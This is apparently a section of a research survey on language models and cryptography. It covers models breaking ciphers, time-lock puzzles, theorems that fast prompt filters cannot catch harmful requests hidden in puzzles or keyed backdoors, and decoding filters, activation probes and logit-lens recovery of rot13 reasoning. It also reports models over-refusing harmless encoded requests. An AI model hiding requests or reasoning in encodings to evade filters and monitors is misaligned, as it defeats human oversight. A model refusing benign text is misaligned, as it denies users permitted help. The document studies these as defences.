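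Fluri and colleagues tested five models on 191 schemes. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of them. Of the other 142, four had known attacks that were too slow for the main group, and the rest had no known practical attack. The table shows the percentage of schemes each model broke at full strength.

| Model | Known practical attack | No known practical attack |
|---|---|---|
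| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 8.9% |

The clearest new result was an attack on SpoC, an encryption scheme from a competition to design encryption for small devices. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found a way to recover its full 128-bit key, which no one had reported before. Mythos 5 also broke a scheme named KINDI and in doing so exposed an error in its published security proof.

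Of the 14 schemes in the second group that were broken at full strength, only these two had a flawed basic design. Two more had incomplete specifications, and the other ten had bugs in their published code. The high scores in the first group partly reflect memory, since the models may have read about the known attacks in training. To check for this, Fluri and colleagues included a scheme whose best attack was published after the models' training data ended. Several models broke it with simpler methods when they had plenty of data, but none rediscovered the published method or succeeded in the hardest settings.

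The results on *CryptanalysisBench* measure skill at breaking cryptography in general, and a success does not always mean that the model read a message. Fifty of the schemes are hash functions, which have no decoder, and some attacks forge a message or a signature.

The models usually failed at a late stage, often identifying the right weakness but running out of time before they had a working program. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. Among the other 142 schemes, which the benchmark also includes in weakened versions, it succeeded on 57 tasks it had failed before. On about 49 of those, the shorter run had already found the weakness. The model had lacked time to build and run an attack, a limit that has little to do with the number of layers in a forward pass.

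The contrast with the 2025 results comes partly from better models and partly from much better conditions. The improvement in the models is clear from *CryptanalysisBench*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, broke 34 under the same conditions.

### How far strong ciphers hold

The strongest ciphers, including full AES, remain unbroken so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven-round AES, a reduced version of the cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. But even an 800-fold speedup only cuts 20 trillion years to 25 billion, and the attack also needs an impossible amount of data.

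The same model did more damage to HAWK, a newer signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. It reduced the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the US standards process.

In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) expects established ciphers such as AES to withstand language models, partly because the designers of these ciphers mix simple operations until no simpler description of the whole remains, which leaves little mathematical structure to exploit. He also argues that experts have already spent thousands of hours searching them for weaknesses. The seven-round result weakens this second argument a little, since a model found something new in one of the most heavily studied ciphers. But Aumasson considers it more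 significant that the model found no stronger attack.

Anthropic is less willing to assume that progress will stop, and notes that many ciphers in use have been studied much less than AES. Other evidence also suggests that designs fail before the hard problems they rely on. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to show that eight published constructions fail at their stated parameters or claims. Each fault lay in how the construction used its underlying assumption.

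Language models have also made progress on some of the mathematical problems that encryption relies on. ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) covers four papers from 30 November on lattice problems, the basis of several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models found the results, which are quantum algorithms. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. For now, a model with tools but no key cannot read messages properly encrypted with AES.

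### What depth still limits

Tools do not help a model that has to answer in its first token, because it cannot run a program before answering. The earlier sections' findings about a single forward pass therefore still apply.

Depth also limits what the model can work out before it calls a tool, including whether a text is encoded and which method to try. The models that Maskey and colleagues tested were only moderately good at naming the method. GPT-4o scored 0.43 without examples and 0.69 with them, where 1 is perfect. But a program can try many common encodings and keep the result that looks like English, so a model with tools often only needs to suspect that the text is encoded. It can also reason in writing before it chooses a method.

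After the program runs, its output enters the model as plain text at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers to understand it. The code and the decoded message are both readable in the model's context. The tool can therefore run a decoder too deep for one pass without adding to the model's opaque serial depth, which measures how much the model can compute without an interpretable step.

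## Time-lock puzzles and filters weaker than the model

Anyone can recover the message in a time-lock puzzle without a key, but only by carrying out a set number of steps one after another. Because decoding is deliberately sequential, these puzzles should be the clearest case of text that a model cannot read in a single pass. They are also used to prove that some models can follow harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can recognise.

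### Repeated squaring

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message, such as a sealed auction bid, so that nobody could read it before a chosen time. Encrypting the bid with a short key and throwing the key away does not work well, because a thousand computers could search for the key a thousand times faster than one, and a lucky searcher could find it early. They needed a computation that extra computers would not speed up.

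They chose repeated squaring. The setter multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get N, and publishes N, a starting number a and a number of steps t. The solver has to find

a^(2^t) mod N

by squaring a, taking the remainder after dividing by N, and doing the same to the result until there have been t squarings. The final number unlocks the message.

The setter can take a shortcut because the powers of a repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) multiplications if a shares no factor with N. The setter can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after dividing by (p − 1)(q − 1), and then needs only a few thousand multiplications even if t is in the trillions.

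For example, take N = 77, which is 7 × 11, with a = 2 and t = 6. The solver squares six times.

| Squaring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

The third result is 25 because 16² = 256 = 3 × 77 + 25. The setter knows the factors 7 and 11, so they can compute (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 2^6 = 64 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With numbers this small, a solver could also factor 77 or notice that the results repeat after four squarings. Neither method is practical when p and q are random primes with hundreds of digits.

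Combining steps in pairs shortens a list of permutations, but it does not speed up repeated squaring. Ten squarings in a row raise a number to the power 1,024, and the quickest known way to do that is to square it ten times. The setter can shrink the exponent only because they know (p − 1)(q − 1), and finding that from N is as hard as factoring N.

Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that they knew of "no obvious way" to do much of the work in parallel. Almost thirty years later, *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) still relied on this as a well-established assumption. It is a stronger assumption than that TC0 is smaller than P, because if the two classes were equal, a constant-depth circuit could do any polynomial number of squarings.

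A large quantum computer could factor N and take the setter's shortcut. Cryptographers have designed puzzles, based on lattice problems, that may resist quantum computers, but they have fewer options than for ordinary encryption. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) notes that its authors know of no way to build a time-lock puzzle from secret-key ciphers such as AES alone.

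### Solving a puzzle by hand and by program

Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, describes a public test of the idea, a puzzle he set in 1999 and expected to take 35 years to solve. It required about 80 trillion squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, a self-taught programmer, Bernard Fabrot, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary PC processor, at about 700,000 squarings a second. A second team needed only two months, using a chip it had programmed for squaring. That was about twenty times faster, but running twenty machines like Fabrot's would not have given the same speedup, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one.

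A language model could not do even one of these squarings in a single pass. Most models can multiply three-digit numbers without written steps, but five-digit numbers are too hard even for leading models, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

In theory, a chain of thought of polynomial length is enough, but it would be enormously long. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) puts the cost of long multiplication or long division of w-bit numbers at around w² tokens. One squaring needs both, so for numbers of 2,048 bits it takes roughly

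2 × 2,048² ≈ 8.4 million tokens

At 100 tokens a second, the model would take 23 hours to write out a single squaring and more than 1,800 years to write out the squarings that Fabrot's processor did in one second.

The model would also have to be almost perfectly accurate, since one wrong digit makes every later result useless. For a 90% chance of completing one squaring, it could make only about one mistake in 80 million tokens. Some reasoning models make mistakes on far smaller numbers. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model got only 14% of six-digit multiplications in base 7 right on its first attempt. Stronger models would do better, but not by enough to solve a real puzzle.

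A model that can run code needs only a short loop to do the squarings. A processor like Fabrot's could do 5 billion of them in the two hours that CryptanalysisBench allowed for each task. A model can therefore solve a puzzle of realistic size, but only with tools.

### A theorem about prompt filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles to prove a limit on filters. The filter in the proof reads each prompt before the model does and either rejects it or passes it on. The filter's designers can try prompts on the model but cannot look inside it. The filter must also let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could reject everything.

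The theorem starts with an ordinary model and a source of innocent prompts. The source must have high entropy, which means that its prompts vary so much that nobody can predict them. For any such model and source, there is a modified model and a second source of prompts with the following properties. The prompts from the second source make the modified model respond as the original would to a harmful request. On nearly all innocent prompts, the modified model behaves exactly like the original. And if repeated squaring is as sequential as cryptographers believe, no filter that runs in far fewer than

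t^ε

steps can distinguish the two sources much better than by guessing. Here t is the number of squarings that the modified model has time to do, and ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1.

The proof works by contradiction. Bits derived from a puzzle's solution look random to anyone who has not done the squarings. Innocent prompts also contain many random choices, so a prompt can hide a puzzle and still look like the others. A fast filter that could detect such prompts could also be used to distinguish those bits from random ones without doing the squarings, which contradicts the assumption. The modified model has time to do the squarings and read the message.

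The entropy condition rules out short prompts. A puzzle with a 2,048-bit N needs more than 4,000 random bits. At Shannon's rate of 1.5 bits per letter, an English prompt must have nearly 3,000 letters to contain that many.

The theorem also requires a large gap between the filter's computation and the model's. If t is 10^12 and ε is 1/2, the theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than a million steps, while the model takes a trillion. For any ε below 1, it does not cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's computation, because t/10 grows faster than t^ε. The theorem establishes only that a suitable ε exists, not its value.

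### Secret keys and harmful outputs

Ball and colleagues also proved results that hold even when the filter is not weaker than the model. The table shows what each result requires. The security parameter λ sets the size of the keys and puzzles.

| What the filter checks | What the construction needs | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A model that can run much longer than the filter | Repeated squaring is sequential | Those that run in far fewer than t^ε steps |
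| Prompts | A secret key shared by the model and the prompt's writer | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts | A private key in the model, with a matching public key that anyone can see | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
| Outputs | A specially defined measure of harm | Repeated squaring is sequential | Those that run in up to 2^(ελ) steps |

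In the two results with keys, the filter can fail even with far more computing power than the model, because it lacks the key. The model needs little computation, since decryption with the key can be as shallow as Naor and Reingold's function, which is in TC0. For a single message, the key can even be a random string as long as the message, in which case the result needs no unproved assumption. But someone has to put the key into the model, so these results assume that the model's maker, or someone who has tampered with the model, is working with the attacker.

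The result on outputs covers even filters that run for longer than the model itself, but it depends on how the proof defines harm. A text counts as harmful if it contains a time-lock puzzle that hides a harmful message, and solving the puzzle may take 2^λ steps. The text does not harm anyone who cannot solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues point out that the number of steps, t, can be smaller, but the guarantee then covers only filters that run in about t^ε steps.

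A smaller t is also more realistic, because the reader of an output often has much more time than the filter. The filter may have a second to decide, while the reader can run a program for a week. Harm can also be hard to judge even when no cryptography is involved. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. But their theorem does not show that such plans are hard to detect, because its proof relies on the hidden puzzle.

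### Intelligence and judgment

Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so no outside filter can make an unsafe model safe. They intend this partly as an objection to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use an AI system without its own goals as a guardrail for more powerful agents.

The theorem shows only that some model defeats every fast filter, not that any deployed model does. Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behavior may be contrived, but they warn that attackers have exploited flaws that once looked purely theoretical. In 2016, for example, an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts as programs. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the Ethereum contracts already contained the flaw, whereas a language model would need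 an extra component that finds and solves puzzles hidden in ordinary text. Normal training gives a model no reason to develop one.

An ordinary transformer would also have trouble running such a component unnoticed. Ball and colleagues count any algorithm that assigns probabilities to the next token as a language model, and it may compute for any length of time before each token. A transformer, however, has a fixed number of layers. Some bits of a squared 2,048-bit number depend on thousands of input bits, so a circuit of two-input gates needs at least about ten steps for each squaring. The upper bound of 11,662 steps for Gemma 3 27B would therefore allow about a thousand squarings in one pass. Fabrot's processor would finish that many in under two milliseconds. The estimate is rough because the gates in the Gemma count carry numbers instead of single bits, but it suggests that a single pass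 gives the model almost no advantage over a filter on this kind of problem.

To do a longer chain of squarings, the model has to write out steps or run code. A filter can read the steps and the code, unless the model has learned to disguise them.

The word "intelligence" is also misleading here, because the theorems show that a filter can fail for lack of time or for lack of a secret, and neither is a lack of intelligence. Squaring a number a billion times takes a long time, but a very simple program can do it. If that program then passed the message to a small classifier, it would defeat the first construction, with the classification done entirely outside the model. A highly intelligent filter would still fail if it had too little time.

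Ball and colleagues argue that developers would have to align a filter as strong as the model, and that if they managed this, they could use the filter in place of the model. This is a serious problem when the filter needs the model's full understanding to recognise harm, but much less of one when it only needs more time to decode a text, because people can inspect and trust a decoding program without aligning it.

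There is little experimental evidence on whether the computation gap matters in practice. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave several kinds of filter increasing budgets and measured how often harmful output got past them. The rate fell as the budgets grew but levelled off above zero for every model and filter. Part of the remaining rate may be measurement error, because they scored harm by looking for keywords, which can count a harmless answer as harmful if it mentions a dangerous subject. The experiment does not test the mechanism in the theorem, because a bigger budget meant more queries to the model, not a longer chain of dependent steps.

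### What a defender can do

One option is to give the filter as much sequential computing time as the model, which removes the condition the first theorem depends on. The filter would have to do the squarings for every prompt, since any of them could contain a puzzle, but the modified model in the proof has to do the same. At worst, the filter would roughly double the computation and the delay. Adding processors would not shorten the delay, so the method is least attractive for a chatbot that has to answer within a second.

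If a model uses a program to solve a time-lock puzzle, the filter can read the decoded message after the program finishes and before the model acts on it. The filter then doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself, which it may be unable to do before the model starts if the puzzle takes two hours. Reading the decoded message takes no more time than reading any other text of the same length.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related result for programs. No check made before a program runs can always decide whether the program will perform a forbidden action. A monitor that watches the program can stop every forbidden action, and nothing else, if it can recognise each one when the program is about to take it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) also shows that checks made in advance have limits. These limits differ from those in Ball and colleagues'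 first theorem because they come from programs that may run forever. More computing time does not remove them, whereas anyone can solve a time-lock puzzle given enough time.

A filter can also refuse any text it cannot read. This would stop an undisguised puzzle, because a 616-digit number is easy to detect, and it would stop base64 that the filter could not decode. But it would also block people who paste in encryption keys, compressed data or a language the filter does not know, and it would not stop the prompts in the theorem, which look like ordinary text.

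Rewriting prompts may work better against hidden messages, since changing the wording can destroy them. Ball and colleagues prove that rewriting also fails if a hidden mark in the text can survive every edit the filter is allowed to make, but they note that nobody can yet make marks that are fully proven to survive. A filter that paraphrased freely would probably remove the message, but it might also change what an innocent user meant.

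The remaining option is to look inside the model. A check could examine the model's internal vectors after the model has decoded a message, so the check would not have to decode the message itself. The theorems on prompt filters do not apply to such a check, because they assume that the filter has no access to the model's weights or internal computation.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a successful defense either. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on certain inputs called triggers. The model with a key in Ball and colleagues' proof is an example. In Christiano and colleagues' game, an attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on a randomly chosen trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender sees the complete function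 and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

If the function belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, the defender can win when the attacker's changes affect few enough inputs. The defender learns from random examples what the function should do, then checks whether its output on the given input matches. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can always win for polynomial-size circuits in general. Their proof assumes that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code does not reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from.

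Whether a defender can detect a backdoor also depends on how it got into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a detector the same way. But if the rule for triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. The argument resembles Kearns and Valiant's about learning to decrypt RSA.

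Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs a representative sample of triggers, which may be difficult to get before an attack. The result also does not cover a key that someone writes directly into the weights.

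## Filters that decode text before judging it

People have used encoded requests to get past the safety training of language models. A developer therefore needs to know which encodings its model can read but its filter can't. Ball and colleagues proved that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but a developer only has to protect its own model and can test which encodings that model reads.

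### Measuring the gap

The test needs only harmless text. Its steps follow from the differences between the four ways of decoding and are not a published standard.

The developer starts with a list of encodings and ciphers, which should include both common and rare versions because GPT-4 could decode rot13 but not most other shifts. For each entry, the developer encodes a few hundred harmless messages and measures what percentage the protected model gets right in each of the four ways: in a single pass, by transcription, with a chain of thought and with tools. The developer also tests the model on plain versions of the same messages for comparison.

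The filter then gets the same messages. A filter returns only a verdict, so a harmless topic has to stand in for harm. The developer might set the filter to flag messages about cooking, then send it encoded messages about cooking and gardening. Its score is

% of cooking messages flagged − % of gardening messages flagged

A filter scores 0 if it flags all encoded text or none of it. If a filter can judge only a fixed set of topics, the developer can retrain a copy on the stand-in topic.

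The gap for an encoding is the highest score the model can get with any method available to its users, minus the filter's score. The table gives an example with invented scores.

| Encoding or cipher (invented scores) | Single pass | Transcription | Chain of thought | Tools | Filter | Gap without tools | Gap with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 60 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 90 | 7 | 10 |
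| Rot13 | 70 | 92 | 98 | 100 | 85 | 13 | 15 |
| Rot7 | 5 | 30 | 95 | 100 | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Vigenère, key in prompt | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| AES, key in prompt | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

In this example, rot7 is the biggest gap for a chatbot without tools, and a program that tries all 25 shifts would close it. AES matters only if the model can run code.

The separate columns also show where a filter could find the decoded text. The invented model can hardly read rot7 in a single pass, so it has to write out the letters, and a filter could check what it writes. With AES, the message appears in the program's output. But the model reads 70% of rot13 messages in a single pass, so their plain text may never appear outside the model. For those messages, the filter has to decode the prompt itself or use the model's internal vectors.

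### DecipherGuard

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that decodes prompts before judging them. The filter extends LlamaGuard, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters that labels a prompt "safe" or "unsafe". LlamaGuard was trained on English text, and the researchers found that it missed most harmful prompts written in other forms.

DecipherGuard first runs an ordinary program that tries to decode the prompt as base64. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the text is Zulu, which a translation service can turn into English. If it is not Zulu, the program tries the possible shifts of a shift cipher until the detector identifies the result as English. LlamaGuard then judges the decoded text.

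The researchers also fine-tuned LlamaGuard on 940 prompts, all of them unsafe. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

They took 1,879 unsafe prompts from four public collections and rewrote each in ten ways. Three of these were base64, a shift cipher and translation into Zulu. The other seven relied on misleading wording or code. This gave 18,790 rewritten prompts, and they kept 80% of them for testing. They also used 2,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each filter caught.

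| Form of the prompt | LlamaGuard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55 | 98.74 |
| Shift cipher | 4.84 | 84.91 |
| Zulu | 32.73 | 76.33 |
| All ten kinds of rewriting | 57.48 | 94.05 |

The paper's introduction gives the overall figure as 92.09% instead of 94.05%. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 39.19% of the rewritten prompts. A perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught 28.67%.

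Yang and colleagues also tested the two additions separately. Adding only the decoding program raised LlamaGuard's overall detection rate from 57.65% to 76.23% on the test prompts. If the program made no difference to the seven kinds of rewriting it does not decode, the average detection rate for the other three would have risen from about 13% to about 75%. LlamaGuard caught 81.64% of the original unsafe prompts, so decoding brought it most of the way back to its normal performance.

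Further training without decoding did better, at 92.31%, and adding the decoding program raised that by less than two points. The retrained filter must have caught at least 74% of the prompts in base64, the shift cipher and Zulu, even if it caught every prompt in the other seven groups. It is unlikely to have learned to decode them from 940 examples. More probably, it learned to treat text that looks like this as unsafe, and nothing in its training set would have corrected that rule.

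The paper does not give false alarms directly, but they follow from its overall score, which is

√(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

DecipherGuard flagged about 1.1% of the safe prompts, as calculated from its score of 96.44% and detection rate of 94.05%. The same calculation gives 0.1% for LlamaGuard, 0.1% with decoding alone and 0.9% with further training alone. Decoding therefore added almost no false alarms. But the safe prompts were all plain text, so we can't tell from this test whether the retrained filter would flag a harmless message in base64.

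The decoding program added 37.7 milliseconds (11%) to a check that took 333 milliseconds. It spent nearly all of that time on shift ciphers, because the language detector has to run again after each shift. Trying every key can't work for general substitution ciphers, which have far too many.

DecipherGuard closes most of the gap for base64 and shift ciphers, regardless of how the model decodes them, because it checks the prompt before the model starts. The gap remains for anything its program cannot decode, including ciphers whose key the prompt supplies in words. DecipherGuard also doesn't check the model's replies.

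### False alarms on encoded text

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the test missing from the DecipherGuard study, though on models' own refusals instead of a filter. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and replaced the letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of four small open models refused.

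| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, lookalikes | Harmless, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |

Llama refused harmful and harmless encoded requests equally often, so its refusals did not indicate whether a request was harmful. Qwen refused harmful requests 61 percentage points more often than harmless ones. If the researchers had tested only harmful requests, Llama would have looked like the safest of the four models on encoded text.

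Some of the false refusals came from the instructions sent with the encoded requests, which mentioned the encoding. When Zhang and colleagues put the same instructions around harmless requests in plain text, Llama refused 83% of them. Qwen refused only 12%, so its false refusals of encoded requests came mostly from the lookalike letters. A fair test of a filter therefore also needs a plain-text version of each message with these instructions. Scoring needs care too, because an automatic judge may count a reply that merely repeats the encoded text as a refusal.

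The result depends on the encoding. When requests were written in the Unicode mathematical bold alphabet, Llama refused 59% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones. Mistral refused every request, harmful or harmless, but it could not read that alphabet.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, examined filters as well as models. They distinguished between a safety system's ability to refuse an encoded instruction and its ability to keep unsafe text out of the output. They asked models only to decode texts, which included harmless passages, harmful instructions and the openings of harmful answers.

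Under this scheme, refusing to decode a harmful instruction counts as a mistake, because decoding a question does not require answering it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often made this mistake. Averaged over four simple ciphers and encodings, it exactly decoded 71% of the harmless texts but only 46% of the harmful instructions and 51% of the harmful answers. GPT-4o's scores differed much less, at 48%, 42% and 47% respectively.

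Maskey and colleagues then added various filters to GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of shift-cipher texts that it still decoded exactly.

| Filter | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 76 | 95 |
| Perplexity filter on the input | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| LlamaGuard on the input | 88 | 73 | 93 |
| LlamaGuard on the output | 91 | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-4o checks its own output | 94 | 10 | 5 |

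The perplexity filter blocked nearly all text in shift ciphers, including harmless text, because any shift cipher produces improbable text. It let nearly all Morse code through, so it didn't block encoded text consistently. LlamaGuard made hardly any difference when it checked the input, because it could not decode the cipher. It worked well on the output, which the model had already turned into English.

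The two output checks barely affected the harmless texts but blocked most of the harmful instructions. Maskey and colleagues call this over-refusal, but whether it is a mistake depends on the user. A moderator has good reason to ask what a suspicious message means, while little is lost if a general chatbot refuses. The harmless sample was small, with 78 texts for each method.

An output check closes the gap for transcription, and for the other ways too if the reply is in plain language. The gap remains if the reply is in an encoding that the filter cannot read. The check can also come too late, since a model with tools may have done something harmful before it replies.

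### Recognising an encoding

A filter that decodes text first has to detect that the text is encoded, and the ability to decode isn't enough for that. For example, the English word "test" is also valid base64. It decodes to the bytes 181, 235 and 45, which are not readable text, so a program that checks its results can reject that decoding.

This approach fails for encrypted text when the filter has no key. In *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, Ibrahim and Salama (2026) tested whether models could name a modern cipher from its output alone. They made 127 files with seven methods, including AES, the older cipher DES, and RSA, and showed them without labels to three models with 31 billion parameters or more. The models named the right method 30.8% of the time on average, while random guessing would give 14.3%. When the prompt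 included file names that revealed the method, the models scored 71.7%.

A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, reached 69.2%. It had the advantages of labelled training examples and ready-made measurements of each file, and it was tested on a larger set of 7,000 files, so the comparison is not direct. Still, the result shows that the files contained information the models did not use.

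Most of that information was in the files' sizes. DES pads messages to a multiple of 8 bytes and AES to a multiple of 16, and one of the other methods always produced 1,088 bytes. A fixed rule based only on size got 47.2% of the 7,000 files right. In a separate comparison, removing measurements of how random the bytes looked raised the random forest's score from 69.8% to 70.8%.

These results apply only partly to simple text encodings. The designers of modern ciphers try to make the output look random, whereas base64 uses a distinctive set of characters and often ends in an equals sign. Two letters picked at random from a long English text match between 6% and 7% of the time, compared with 3.8% for random letters. Shift ciphers and other substitution ciphers change which letters are common but not how often two letters match, so a filter can detect these ciphers without solving them. A filter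 also doesn't need to tell two strong ciphers apart if it has neither key.

A small program may still recognise encoded text better than a language model does. Giving a model such programs also helped in the ACTS tests, where an agent that could measure the files with standard tools, but had no file names, got 41.3% right.

If a filter recognizes encoded text but can't decode it, it still can't judge the content. It can then pass the text to a stronger checker, wait for the model's decoded version, or refuse the request.

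### Classifiers on the model's activations

As mentioned in the previous section, some filters look inside the protected model. These are usually small classifiers that take the model's internal vectors, called activations, as input.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how such a classifier works. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives a prompt of n tokens the score

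(1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

where x_j is the model's vector for token j at one layer and w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. A score above some threshold counts as harmful. The model has to compute the vectors anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, found that their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a separate language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

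Combining the probe with a language model gave even better results. The probe classified the clear cases, and the language model classified the roughly 8% of prompts with middling probe scores. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

Probes can fail on text unlike their training examples. Those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues changed the design. None of the test sets they list is devoted to encoded text. Their probes also check only the prompt. If a model decodes a message in its chain of thought or with a program, the meaning appears in the activations only after the prompt, so the probe would have to keep running while the model writes.

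*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) directly tests probes on enciphered text, using versions of Llama 3.1 70B trained to use various ciphers. OpenAI's moderation filter caught at most 0.2% of harmful prompts in any of seven enciphered forms. A linear probe on the model's activations caught between 96.8% and 100% of them. Three of the seven forms were absent from the probe's training data, and one of those three belonged to a different family of ciphers.

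When the researchers trained the probe on plain text alone, it did poorly on new ciphers, but it did much better once they added a single family of ciphers to the training data. They take this as evidence that the probe learned a notion of harm that does not depend on the cipher.

A simpler explanation is that the probe flagged any enciphered text. All the enciphered prompts in the benchmark were harmful, so such a probe would also have scored 100%. The benchmark's harmless prompts, which the probe rarely flagged, were in plain text. Only a test with harmless enciphered prompts, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, could distinguish between the two explanations.

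*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for the more hopeful reading. The researchers applied existing probes, without retraining, to versions of Llama 3.1 that had each learned one of five ciphers. They report that once a model can decode a cipher, its activations reliably reflect the meaning of the text. This differs from the earlier finding that probes need enciphered training examples, though the two studies used different probes and ciphers.

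In principle, a probe on the model's activations can screen encoded prompts that the model reads in a single pass, whereas a check on written text would have to decode them first. The probe can still miss encodings that change the activations in ways its training did not cover.

### Recovering rot13 from inside a model

A probe returns only a score, so a person cannot check the content of the message. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, recovered the text itself. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to write its chain of thought in rot13 and its final answer in English. They had to train it because none of the open models they tried reasoned legibly in rot13 when prompted to.

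They then gave the model 50 multi-step questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. In its rot13 reasoning, it named the correct person 73.5% of the time and the correct state 83.7%.

Fang and Marks read the reasoning without using the cipher by translating each layer's vectors into tokens, a technique called the logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues also used in their study of filler. In the middle and later layers, the tokens were often the English form of the rot13 word the model was writing. The technique worked best around layer 58 of 80. The model apparently chose an English word first and converted it to rot13 in its last layers.

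They turned this into an automatic procedure:

1. Record the model's vectors at layer 58 for every token of the encoded reasoning.
2. Translate each vector into its most likely token and drop repeated words.
3. Keep only the tokens that score above a confidence threshold.
4. Have a small language model rewrite the remaining words as a readable paragraph.

A larger model scored the recovered text against the true reasoning. Text from layer 58 scored much higher than text from layer 40, and the confidence threshold raised the scores further. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 hardly helped.

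The procedure never uses the rule for rot13, so it could cover a case that DecipherGuard misses, in which a model writes in a code that isn't on a list. A filter could then judge the recovered paragraph like any other text. But the experiment covers only text that the model writes, and recovering an encoded prompt as the model reads it would need a separate test.

Fang and Marks also warn that their model may have been unusually easy to read. They made its training examples by converting English reasoning into rot13, which put little pressure on the model to stop using English internally. A code that emerged during other kinds of training might not correspond to English word for word. The model had probably already seen rot13.

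### Anthropic's classifiers

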